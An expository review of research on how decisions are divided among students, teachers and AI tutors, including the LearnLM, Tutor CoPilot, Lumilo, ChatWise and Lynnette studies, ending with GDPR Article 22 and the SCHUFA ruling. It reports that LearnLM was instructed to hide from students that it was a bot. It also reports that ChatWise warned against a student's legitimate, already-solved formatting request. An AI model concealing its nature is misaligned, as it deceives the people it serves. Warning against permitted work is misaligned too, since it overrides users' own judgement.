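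The person who directs the task is often not the person leading the dialogue. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 320 turns from conversations in which one person gave another instructions. The instruction giver held the task initiative in every turn, but the follower led the dialogue in 43 of them (13 per cent). Counting only who led the dialogue would wrongly suggest that the follower had some control over the task. In conversations about planning rail freight, different people held the task initiative and the dialogue initiative in about a quarter of turns.

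The distinction is harder to apply to tutoring, because a tutor can propose an action in the form of a question. For example, the instructions for the AI tutor that Eedi tested include the sample question "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?" This suggests what the student should try next, whereas asking how she got her answer leaves the next step to her. Even on the freight conversations, three coders agreed less about who held the task initiative (a kappa of 0.57) than about who held the dialogue initiative (0.69). Chu-Carroll and Brown think this is partly because one side held the task initiative almost all the time, which makes kappa unreliable.

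### A human tutor behind every message

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, a language model that Google had trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. After a mistake, 91 of the students got only a written hint. For the other 74, a wrong answer to the first question in a unit opened a chat with a tutor. The platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's drafts before it went out. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

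The students had some control over this help. They could ask for a tutor at any time and could cancel a session, but cancelling brought up a written hint, so they couldn't refuse help altogether. They also couldn't refuse just the AI, because they didn't know when it was drafting. They had agreed beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not the AI was drafting, and LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to let students know it was a bot.

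The table gives the results, adjusted for how well students had done before the trial.

| After a wrong answer, students who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

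Both kinds of tutoring worked much better than hints for correcting the mistake. Supervised LearnLM's lead over human tutors alone on the next unit, 5.5 percentage points, is less certain (plausible range −1.4 to 12.4). The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that supervised LearnLM was better on this measure. Because a human tutor supervised the AI, the results don't show how well LearnLM would teach on its own. They also don't show whether the tutors' edits helped, because no student received the unedited drafts.

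### What the approvals show

Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. In another 2 per cent, they edited only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. Many of the other edits were substantial, and the median edit changed 59 characters.

Pace was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3 per cent. LearnLM was instructed to favour questions over answers, and its questions sometimes continued after a student had had enough. One tutor described a typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In one session, LearnLM produced a question asking a student to explain why a correct answer was right, and the tutor replaced it with an explanation. Another 33.6 per cent of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 per cent changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM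 couldn't do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

The tutors therefore had effective authority over whether to ask a question or explain, and they used it often, but they could use it on only one message at a time. If they had been allowed to rewrite LearnLM's instructions, they might have avoided many of the roughly 410 edits they made for pace.

The researchers report that none of the 3,617 drafts were harmful and only five had factual errors. In one, LearnLM told a student that he had chosen "certain" when he had chosen "impossible", and another contained the Chinese word for triangle. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes an audit of all the drafts, but its account of the search for errors covers only those that tutors had edited or rewritten. That search would have missed any error in a message that a tutor approved. Nobody planted errors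 in the drafts, so the approval rate doesn't show how many bad messages the tutors would have caught.

The approval rate is also calculated per message, but a student experiences a whole session, which typically had about eight turns. If tutors had made their larger changes at random, only about one session in nine would have contained none (0.764⁸ ≈ 0.12). The changes probably clustered in difficult sessions, which would make the true share higher. Even so, many students must have had a conversation that a person had visibly altered, which isn't apparent from the 76 per cent figure.

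Supervision also takes time. After the trial, six tutors handled as many practice chats as they could while six colleagues played the students. Each tutor kept 3.5 chats going at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it, which the researchers convert to about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35. At eight messages a session, that leaves 11 seconds for each draft. A tutor can read a one-line message in that time but can't do much to check whether it suits the student. Using LearnLM cut the estimated cost of a session by 13.6 per cent. To save much more, a company would have to give tutors less time per message or let some messages go out unread.

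Google built this version of LearnLM from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much weaker than current models. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but most of the edits for pace were to messages with no factual errors. Those edits reflect a disagreement about how far to push a student, and a more capable model with the same instructions could push just as hard.

### Suggestions only when the tutor asks

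In the LearnLM trial, a supervising tutor had to deal with an AI draft at every turn. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that let tutors write their own messages and ask for AI suggestions only when they wanted them. The researchers randomly gave 388 online mathematics tutors access to the tool and compared them with 395 who worked without it. The tutors taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States.

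Tutor CoPilot appeared as a button in the tutoring software. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nothing until a tutor pressed it, then proposed three replies based on different teaching strategies. The tutor could edit one, ask for a new version, pick another strategy from a list, or ignore them all. Tutors therefore decided when the AI drafted replies as well as whether to use them, whereas the LearnLM tutors could only respond to what the AI had drafted.

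Tutors used the tool in 599 of 2,014 sessions, or about 30 per cent, and 239 of the 388 tutors used it at least once. The researchers sent no reminders. Interviewed tutors generally found the tool helpful, but complained that some suggestions were too advanced for the children and needed simplifying. In sessions where tutors used the tool, they clicked about ten times, either to open it or to switch to another strategy. The clicks show how often tutors wanted a suggestion, but not how often they sent one.

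Students had to pass a short test to move on to the next lesson. They passed in 66 per cent of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62 per cent when the tutor didn't. Among students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate rose from 56 to 65 per cent. Tutors with access were somewhat more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, and less likely to offer generic encouragement.

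Wang and colleagues also estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. This is roughly the 4-point gain divided by the share of sessions in which tutors used it (29 per cent). The calculation assumes that access made no difference in the other sessions. That may be wrong, because tutors could reuse good questions the tool had suggested earlier, and those with access had also received extra training. If either helped students, the effect of using the tool in a given session is smaller than 14 points.

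The Tutor CoPilot study found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, but most students had few sessions with a tutor who had the tool. The difference between Tutor CoPilot's 4 points and LearnLM's 5.5 doesn't show that students learn more when AI drafts every message, because the trials used different tests and different groups of students. Tutor CoPilot's comparison group also had less skilled tutors than the experienced teachers at Eedi in the LearnLM trial, which left more room for improvement.

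Neither arrangement gave students much say over the AI. Only tutors could see Tutor CoPilot, so students could not ask for or decline its suggestions.

### Teachers who can see who is stuck

Both of these tools support a tutor who is already talking to a student, but a classroom teacher must first decide whom to help. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that show a teacher live information about students working with an AI tutor. Icons in the teacher's view mark students who are idle, answer too fast, make many errors, or keep working on a problem without making progress. Two icons concern the student's own right to ask for help. One marks students who use too many hints, and the other marks those who avoid hints they seem to need.

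The teacher decides what to do about an icon. One teacher told The Hechinger Report that he could sometimes correct a student's step from across the room. Giving Compass's summary of the story adds that he could stop the class for a group lesson if few students had mastered a skill, or take aside several students who were struggling with the same skill. The glasses gave him better information for these decisions, but neither the glasses nor his decisions changed how the AI tutor gave hints or chose problems.

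An experiment with the Lumilo glasses covered 286 middle-school students in 18 classes with eight teachers. Teachers had the full glasses in some classes, a version with only basic data in others, and no glasses in the rest. Students learned more with the full glasses than in either other group. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that the glasses appeared to lead teachers to spend more time with students who had weaker earlier results, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger students.

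Some of the benefit may have come from students knowing the teacher was watching, since they were less likely to try to game the software even when the teacher saw only basic data. But being watched doesn't easily explain why the full glasses worked better than the basic ones, so the extra information probably helped too. Not every student would welcome being watched, given how much the German students interviewed by Nagashima and colleagues wanted to control their data.

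The software still influences which students the teacher visits, because it determines when persistence counts as unproductive. A busy teacher may also assume that a student with no icon is doing fine. Teachers did have some influence over the design. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) describe in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* how they developed Lumilo with teachers over several rounds.

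The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is funding Lumilo 2, the next version of the tool, until June 2027. According to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), it will offer teachers decision support as well as information. If that support includes suggesting which student to visit, a school would want to know how often teachers visit a different student instead, and whether they are right to do so.

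### An AI that comments on how students use AI

Software can also give unrequested advice about asking for help. ChatWise, the browser extension mentioned earlier, reads a student's requests to ChatGPT and comments on them, but doesn't change ChatGPT's answers. When one student asked ChatGPT for options, ChatWise asked what they had already considered and hoped to achieve.

Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agency that such a tool can affect:

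- Task agency is authority over the direction, order and pace of the work.
- Cognitive agency is authority over which thinking the student does herself and which she hands to an AI.
- Interaction agency is authority over how the AI takes part, including when it comments, how prominently and in how much detail.

In a workshop, 18 postgraduates worked on a writing or programming task, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise added. The researchers compared each ChatWise comment with what the student typed next. Students' messages tended to fit the advice when they were explaining the task or what they already knew, but students tended to bypass it when they wanted complete code, a full draft or a small change of wording. The researchers didn't report how often each happened. The comparison also can't show that ChatWise caused the changes, since students were also reading ChatGPT's answers.

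Some students welcomed the comments, and one said that ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought it misjudged them. A programming student who had already solved the problem asked ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, and ChatWise responded with a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another student followed its advice to break the problem into smaller steps, but ChatWise objected that the smaller requests were also too direct.

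ChatWise was meant to protect these students' cognitive agency. The first student had already exercised that agency by solving the problem alone and deciding to delegate the formatting. The warning replaced the student's judgement about what to delegate with the software's assessment. This loss of control was limited because ChatWise couldn't block requests and students could ignore its comments. But they couldn't correct its assessments, and its comments sometimes covered the box they were typing in.

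A more effective version of ChatWise could take more authority away from students. Three students said they had little reason to read the comments once ChatGPT had produced a finished answer, and in 10 of the 17 storyboards that students drew, they moved the comment to before the request was sent, which would give them a chance to think first. But if ChatWise blocked a student's request until she had addressed its comment, she might gain some cognitive agency but would lose task agency, because she couldn't proceed, and interaction agency, because she couldn't dismiss the comment.

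The students' designs suggest ways to avoid this. One group proposed a small card that a student could dismiss or reply to. Another proposed keeping a history of comments, because ChatWise's comments had disappeared before some students were ready to read them. Nobody has tested these designs, and the participants knew more than most students about AI and interface design. Younger students might dismiss every card, which would preserve their interaction agency but defeat the purpose of the tool.

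### How students redirect and refuse help

Students can also take control without a second AI to prompt them. For *A Theoretical Framework of Student Agency in AI-Assisted Learning*, Dai and Lai (2025) collected conversations with AI tools from 26 students at an Australian university in July 2023. They then interviewed each student for up to two hours about why they had typed what they did.

One engineering student, whom the researchers call John, was designing a wallet and gave ChatGPT a detailed list of requirements. When he asked for a wallet that felt smooth, it suggested a "smooth texture". He judged that it had only paraphrased his request instead of turning it into a requirement he could design for. Other students pointed out errors and rephrased their requests until they got something useful. One started new conversations so that earlier exchanges wouldn't influence the answers.

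Some students decided not to use AI for particular tasks. One never used ChatGPT for literature reviews or public datasets because it might make things up. Another noticed that she was relying on it too much for ideas and set aside times to come up with her own. A third tried several prompts and then asked a professor, who could solve in a few words a problem that had lasted for days.

In these cases, students held the task initiative as well as the dialogue initiative. They set the goal and judged the proposals. But the researchers had recruited students who had used AI daily for at least four months, and the students chose which conversations to share. Dai and Lai's study therefore shows what experienced users can do, not how often students in general do it. These students could also stop using ChatGPT or go elsewhere whenever they liked, while a 13-year-old whose lesson opens a tutoring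 chat after each mistake has less freedom to leave.

### Who should set the level of help?

Teachers may not want students to have that much freedom, particularly when an AI system can do the whole assignment. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, asked 50 programming teachers and 90 students how much help such tools should give. Among the teachers, 62 per cent preferred indirect help, such as hints, while 68 per cent of the students preferred direct help.

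The two groups were closer than these figures suggest. Both rated requests for the AI to write code as the least valuable for learning. When asked for the highest level of help a course should allow, students most often chose a step-by-step plan, which was also among the teachers' most common choices. Evidently, many students who wanted direct help didn't want finished code. Both groups also gave low ratings to guiding questions, the style of help that LearnLM's instructions called for and its supervisors often cut short.

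Both groups most often preferred that the instructor set a maximum and students choose within it. Very few in either group wanted the system to control everything. These are stated preferences, and over half of the students had been programming for six months or less, so their views may change as they gain experience.

Under this arrangement, an instructor might allow hints, plans and examples but no finished code. A student can then go straight to an example while her classmate starts with a hint. The instructor could also set different maximums for practice and graded work.

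Ma and colleagues also suggest that the tool start with indirect help and offer more only if the student remains stuck. Someone then has to decide what counts as stuck. If the software decides by counting failed attempts, students lose part of the choice that most respondents wanted them to share. If the student decides by pressing a button, she can get more help straight away. As a compromise, the tool could let her press the button but ask her to explain a key piece of the code afterwards, which is close to another of the researchers' suggestions.

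The maximum applies only inside the course's own tool. Ma and colleagues note that students may turn to more direct tools if help comes too slowly. If the instructor sets the maximum too low, a student can open ChatGPT in another tab and set her own level of help. The instructor will then have less influence over her than with a higher maximum.

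## Do students learn more when they or their teachers keep a decision?

An instructor who sets a maximum level of help keeps authority over that decision whether or not her students learn more as a result. Claims about authority and claims about learning need different evidence, though people often merge them. Researchers can use logs, planted errors and trial runs to find out who decides. To find out whether students benefit, they have to compare students whose decisions were divided differently, preferably on a test taken without help. The students whom teachers reassigned in Cognitive Tutor scored lower than similar classmates, though perhaps not because of the reassignment. FeedbackWriter's students wrote better revisions but did no better on the later test.

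There can be good reasons to leave a decision with a person even if this doesn't raise test scores. A teacher may have to answer for a grade, or a student may need practice in judging her own work. But someone who defends a human veto for these reasons shouldn't also claim that it improves learning unless an experiment supports that claim.

### Three versions of a Python course

In *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020) varied how much learners could choose and how much information they received. They randomly assigned 79 novice programmers, mostly university and community college students, to three versions of Codeitz, a website that teaches basic Python.

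In the two high-agency versions, learners saw a map of all the concepts and could open any lesson or exercise. One of these, the informed version, also recommended exercises and showed a bar for the learner's estimated mastery of each concept. In the low-agency version, learners had the recommendations and the bars but no map. The software chose the next exercise, and learners could do it, read the related lesson or go back to earlier material. Everyone used Codeitz for about a week and took an hour-long test when they felt ready.

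| Version | People | Median exercises completed (of 43) | Median test score (of 39.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, high agency | 23 | 43 | 23.0 |
| Informed, high agency | 25 | 43 | 23.5 |
| Informed, low agency | 31 | 29 | 21.8 |

Test scores did not differ significantly between the versions, but 79 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. After adjustment for earlier programming courses and confidence, the low-agency learners could plausibly have scored from 4.4 points lower to 5.8 points higher than the uninformed high-agency group.

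Xie and colleagues suggest, based on the number of exercises completed, that agency and information may have increased motivation. Learners with more agency completed clearly more exercises, but the extra information made no visible difference, since both high-agency groups had a median of 43. The count also may not measure motivation, because people may complete more of a list when they can see all of it. High-agency learners could see everything they hadn't finished, while one low-agency learner complained of not knowing how many topics there were.

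The low-agency group also did a third fewer exercises and scored about the same. Either the last dozen exercises taught people little, or the software picked useful ones. That might be a reason for someone with limited time to let the software choose.

### Was choosing a burden?

Xie and colleagues think giving students more agency and information failed to improve learning because it made decisions burdensome. Three of the seven low scorers in the informed high-agency group struggled to choose their own path. One low scorer in that group kept getting lost and would have preferred the software to pick the next lesson.

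This evidence is thin. The researchers compared the comments of the highest and lowest scorers, but people who find Python hard may well blame the layout. The researchers also didn't measure how much effort the choices took. If choosing had been a serious burden, people with more choice might also have given up sooner, but they completed more exercises.

Poor information explains this at least as well. Some recommendations jumped to material learners hadn't met, and some exercises relied on concepts the map didn't show as prerequisites. Only 53 per cent of those who saw the recommendations found them even moderately important in deciding what to do next.

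Learners may also have made few real choices. Many looked for an intended order in the map and followed it. Xie and colleagues describe the same problem in a mathematics game. Children could play the mini-games in any order but tended to follow a dotted line connecting them, and they learned no more or less than children with fewer choices. Letting learners choose the order of their work can't improve that order if nearly all of them take the same route.

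Researchers could test the burden explanation by randomly varying how many exercises they offer, keeping the quality of the options the same, and asking people after each choice how hard it was to make. If the burden is the problem, a short list should work better than a long one.

### Picking from a short list

In shared control, the software narrows the options and the student picks one. This compromise has some support. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* cites a study in which students with moderate agency in a learning game learned more than those with none or a lot.

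*Selecting Learning Tasks* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2008) separated the effect of choosing tasks from the effect of getting suitable ones. In the study, 55 health sciences students used a simulator to learn about diet and body weight. For half of them, the software adapted the difficulty and the amount of support to the student's performance and reported mental load. Within each half, some students got one task at a time and others picked from three.

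Students with adapted tasks scored 13.6 out of 17 on a test a week later, compared with 12.0 for the others. Letting students pick had no significant effect on the score, but it raised the effort they said they put into learning from 4.07 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale.

The paper's abstract sounds more positive. It says that shared control led to higher "task involvement", which it describes as higher learning outcomes combined with more effort. The formula for this is

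task involvement = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₑ) / √2,

where *z*ₜ is the student's test score and *z*ₑ the reported effort, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A student who tries harder and learns nothing extra gets a higher result. The effort may be worth having, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to more learning.

The students also had little to decide. The three tasks differed only in surface features, which didn't affect what the student had to learn. The benefit came from the difficulty level, which the software had already set.

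*Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2009) reports a second experiment, which tested whether the choice of problems was too dull. In it, 94 vocational students studied genetics through 12 inheritance problems. Some students chose from three problems that differed from the previous one in both species and trait, while others chose from three that closely resembled it. A week later, the first group scored 7.0 out of 12 on new problems and the second 5.3, but neither did significantly better than students who had no choice. Choosing among similar problems may be worse than choosing among varied ones because the decision makes no difference.

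School experiments have produced similar results. In *Gamification of Joint Student/System Control over Problem Selection*, Long and Aleven (2014) tested several versions of Lynnette, an algebra tutor, with 267 middle-school pupils over five lessons. In four versions, the tutor decided when a pupil had mastered a level, and the pupil picked the problems within that level. Pupils using these versions did not learn more or enjoy the tutor more than those whose tutor made every choice.

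The rewards attached to a choice did matter, because they gave pupils a reason to use it badly. Two of the versions let pupils repeat problems they had already solved, and one of these also awarded stars for performance. With stars, 16 of 33 pupils repeated at least one problem in full, compared with 7 of 31 without them. The pupils who could earn stars also scored significantly lower on the final test.

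A sixth group played DragonBox, a commercial algebra game. They enjoyed it more than the others enjoyed Lynnette and solved about 140 equations each, compared with 36 in the other groups, but didn't get significantly better at solving equations on paper.

One later experiment with Lynnette, involving 294 pupils, does favour shared control. Some pupils chose their own level, while the software used a tutorial, feedback on each choice and stars for good choices to teach them to stop practising what they had mastered. They gained slightly more than pupils for whom the software chose everything (*d* = 0.30), although most pupils had scored so high beforehand that they had little room to improve. Those who chose their own level picked one they had already mastered only 1.4 per cent of the time, so they practised much the same material as the software would have given them, and better choices can't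 explain much of their extra gain. The tutorial and feedback may have made pupils think more about their learning, but the comparison group had neither, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of being allowed to choose.

### What pupils base their choices on

Showing pupils an estimate of their mastery may help them choose. In an earlier study with Lynnette, pupils who saw no such estimate chose already-mastered problems 34 per cent of the time. But the estimate can also discourage them from choosing what they need.

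In *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024), Borchers, Ooge and colleagues interviewed six American middle-school students about mock-ups of a homework app. In some versions the app chose the problem, in others the student did, and in others the student chose a skill and the app chose a problem. Some mock-ups also showed how the student's mastery bars would change after a good, bad or usual performance.

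The students strongly preferred having some control, and four of the six often based their choices on the fear that a bar would go down. One said they would never again pick a skill with a predicted drop. Another would let the app choose on good mathematics days and pick something easier on bad ones.

After two correct answers, the mastery estimate for the student in the earlier worked example could rise 4 percentage points on the next question or fall 20. A cautious student might refuse the question that would show whether she had learned the skill. The app's "usual" forecast would look better because it would show her estimate rising by about 1 point on average, since she would probably answer correctly. All six students liked this forecast best.

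The interviews can't show whether students would learn more with such an app, because nobody practised with a working version or took a test. Simulations based on real student data suggest that students who choose cautiously would waste time on unnecessary practice, and that a few limits on their choices would prevent most of it.

An app can also influence choices without limiting them. In *Nudging Adolescents Towards Recommended Maths Exercises with Gameful Rewards* (Ooge, De Braekeleer and Verbert, 2024), 154 adolescents chose from sets of exercises suited to their level. Rewards for taking the recommended exercises led them to choose harder ones, with no loss in short-term learning. Labels showing difficulty had no such effect. The rewards improved students' choices, whereas Long and Aleven's stars made them worse, because the two systems rewarded different things.

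An average can also hide differences in how students use the same right. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (2025) found four distinct patterns in how 98 fifth-graders set the difficulty of their practice while the software picked the tasks. The same right might help students who follow one pattern but not those who follow another.

### Adding a person to an AI tutor

When a person supervises an AI tutor, students may benefit from the supervision or just from having a person there. Lu and colleagues report that two 2025 studies found human–AI tutoring more effective than AI tutoring alone in middle-school mathematics. One is *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* by Gurung, Lin and colleagues.

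A human tutor can overrule the AI, but can also explain, encourage, and notice when a pupil has stopped working. A comparison between AI alone and AI with a tutor measures the combined effect of all four. It is good evidence for employing tutors, but it doesn't show that their power to overrule the AI is what helps.

The trials of supervised AI described earlier can't show this either, because none of them had an AI-only group. Supervision may also benefit the supervisor. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, several of the tutors who supervised LearnLM said they had learned new teaching practices from its drafts.

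An experiment could test whether the tutors' edits help students learn. Tutors would edit the AI's drafts as usual, but in a random half of the sessions the student would receive the original drafts, except where the tutor had corrected an error or removed something harmful. Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, so a trial of that size would contain plenty of edits. If students learned equally well either way, tutors could spend less time on wording and more on finding errors.

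Students can also do better when they have more control and a teacher has less. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* compared an AI instructor with a human teacher and an online course. Students could pause or speed up the AI's lectures and ask questions at any time. They rated their control 0.73 points higher than the human teacher's students did and 0.42 points higher than those on the online course. The paper also reports better academic performance. But the AI instructor answered students' questions immediately, which could have improved their performance even if they had felt no more in control.

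### With the AI and without it

Most of these experiments tested students without the software, which matters even more when an AI can do the work for them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without help.

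Some classes practiced with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give a full solution to anyone who asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and advice on common mistakes.

Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as those without AI, so their higher practice scores didn't indicate extra learning. Yet the GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better.

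GPT Base let students decide how much help to take, while GPT Tutor's designers and the teachers had made much of that decision for them. The students with less authority over help did better on the exam, which is a serious objection to the idea that giving students more control always helps them learn.

The two tutors also differed in accuracy, because GPT-4 often got the problems wrong by itself, whereas GPT Tutor had the right answers. Lu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI errors harm learning, while Bastani and colleagues emphasise that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The experiment ran in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If errors caused much of the harm, a plain chatbot should now do less harm. If students' reliance on the chatbot caused it, a more accurate one could do more harm, because students would have even less reason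 to work anything out.

In *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2025), Fan, Tang and colleagues studied what students stop doing when an AI helps. They randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing analytics tools, or no extra support. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but didn't gain significantly more knowledge of the topic or apply it better elsewhere. The groups were equally motivated afterwards.

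They did differ in how often, and in what order, they planned, checked and evaluated their work. The researchers call a habit of leaving such thinking to the AI "metacognitive laziness". That term goes further than the evidence, because one laboratory session can't show a habit, and a student who lets ChatGPT check her essay may be delegating sensibly, as she would with a spellchecker. Borchers and colleagues, who proposed the Agency Allocation Framework, are more careful. They warn that learners who rely heavily on AI may get less practice regulating their own work, but add that the evidence is still accumulating.

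### Giving decisions back

Students need certain skills to choose their own tasks well, but they can practise those skills only by choosing. Corbalan, van Merriënboer and Kicken call this the self-directed learning paradox in *Shared Control Over Task Selection*. It is a problem for any plan to let software decide until students know enough to take over. Shared control is meant to solve it by having the software gradually widen students' options.

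A drop in automatic hints doesn't by itself show that a tutor is giving decisions back to students. Suppose the tutor opens 80 of every 100 hints in September and a student requests the other 20. By December she requests 70. She may have learned when to ask for help. The vendor may instead have raised the number of wrong answers that triggers a hint from three to five, so she has to ask if she wants one sooner. Or she may have found that requesting enough hints reveals the answer.

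To tell these apart, we need to know how often she asks for help and how well she judges when she needs it. The tutor could withhold all help on a small random sample of problems to estimate when she is stuck. Suppose she asks for help 40 per cent of the times she is stuck in September and 75 per cent in December, and in both months asks 10 per cent of the times she isn't stuck. Her discernment, the *d*′ used earlier for teachers who check scores, rises from 1.03 to 1.96. If in December she instead asks 40 per cent of the times she isn't stuck, her *d*′ that month is only 0.93, which means she is asking more but judging no better than in September.

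A study also has to remove the tutor's support for a while, because a student may choose well only while its prompts are on the screen. The later Lynnette experiment came close to testing this. After the first phase, it removed the tutorial, feedback and stars, and let some pupils choose their own levels for two more lessons. Those who had received the training chose levels they had already mastered 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for those whose tutor had previously chosen everything. The difference wasn't significant. The training had no visible lasting effect on their choices, but both groups chose so well that there was little room to improve. Pupils who could choose also learned no more in this phase than those who couldn't.

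Mitrovic and Martin tried a gradual handover in a tutor for SQL, a database language. Weaker students began with problems the system selected and later selected their own. They learned under this arrangement, but the study didn't show that it worked better than leaving the choice with the system or the student throughout.

These experiments were also short:

| Experiment | Time with the software | Final test |
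|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | About a week | When the learner felt ready |
| Corbalan and colleagues (2008) | One session | A week later |
| Corbalan and colleagues (2009) | Twelve problems | A week later |
| Long and Aleven | Five lessons | Right after the lessons |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions | At the end of each session |
| Fan, Tang and colleagues | One session | After the task |

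None of these studies followed what happened over a term when students got a decision back. Even the exam in Turkey came right after the practice, so it shows what students could do without the AI that day, not months later. Longer records exist, such as Cognitive Tutor's two years of logs, but throughout that time teachers kept the right to move a student.

A school with enough classes could run the missing study in one year. In a random half of the classes, the tutor would keep opening hints and choosing problems until June. In the others, students would take over the decision about hints in November and the choice of problems in February. In June, all the classes would spend two weeks on a new topic with the tutor's prompts and recommendations switched off, then take an unaided test, followed by another in September. The school would compare the two groups' scores, when they asked for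 help and which problems they chose. If students who had taken over the decisions made better ones in June but scored the same, the school would have to decide how much it values that skill.

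## When does the law count a human as the decision-maker?

A teacher who confirms every grade an AI system proposes may be using her own judgement or only pressing a button. The difference can determine whether her school has complied with the law, even if her students learn equally well either way. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

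Article 22 allows such decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. Safeguards apply in all three cases. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can have a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

### A score that was already a decision

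Organisations can often point to an employee who approved the result. The leading judgment on whether that makes the decision a human one is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had estimated how likely a customer was to repay a loan, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

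The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a score that was too low led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court feared that companies could get round Article 22 if the score counted as only preparation. SCHUFA would then have made no decision, and a human would have been involved in the bank's decision, so the customer would have had no automated decision to challenge.

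In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows concludes from the judgment that Article 22 can apply to a company that only supplies a score, and that it is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it first. The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring, however. Michalsons, another law firm, notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

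### A teacher who changes three grades in a hundred

Suppose an AI system proposes final grades for 100 essays and the teacher changes three. The GDPR applies because the Court held in Nowak (2017) that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

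A confirmed grade is a decision. Under SCHUFA, whether the AI's proposed grade was already a decision depends on how strongly the teacher drew on it. She changed only three of the 100 grades, which suggests that she drew on the proposals heavily but doesn't prove it. If she wrote down her own mark for each essay before seeing the AI's, she could have agreed with it 97 times without drawing on it.

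The overall rate may also be the wrong measure, because the Court was concerned with how often a bad score led to a refusal. Suppose the AI proposed 95 passes and five fails, and the teacher changed three of the fails to passes. She confirmed 97 per cent of all the grades but only 40 per cent of the fails, far from "almost all cases". If she had instead moved three passes up a grade, she would still have confirmed 97 per cent of the grades, including every fail.

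Whether the reasoning in SCHUFA applies to schools is unsettled. In that case, two organisations each controlled part of the process, which risked leaving the customer without legal protection. A school that runs grading software is usually responsible for both the proposed grade and the final one, so the same risk may not arise.

A court might then ask directly whether the teacher's review was real. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated, because her involvement is a "token gesture". A teacher who sees a proposed mark of 62 and a confirm button, but never opens the essay, would probably fail this test.

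The same guidelines give university admission as an example of a significant effect. A final grade that determines whether someone gets a degree very likely qualifies, and a mark for one piece of homework very likely doesn't. Twenty quizzes worth 2 per cent each are harder to classify, because none matters much alone but together they make up 40 per cent of the grade.

Even if all three conditions are met, the school may have an exception. For example, national education law could authorise automated grading with safeguards. Consent is a weak basis for an exception because students can hardly refuse their own school. The GDPR's preamble states that such automated decisions should not concern a child, but under the guidelines, this is not an absolute ban.

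Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a wider reform of digital law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the rewrite would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The current Article 22 applies until the reform becomes law.

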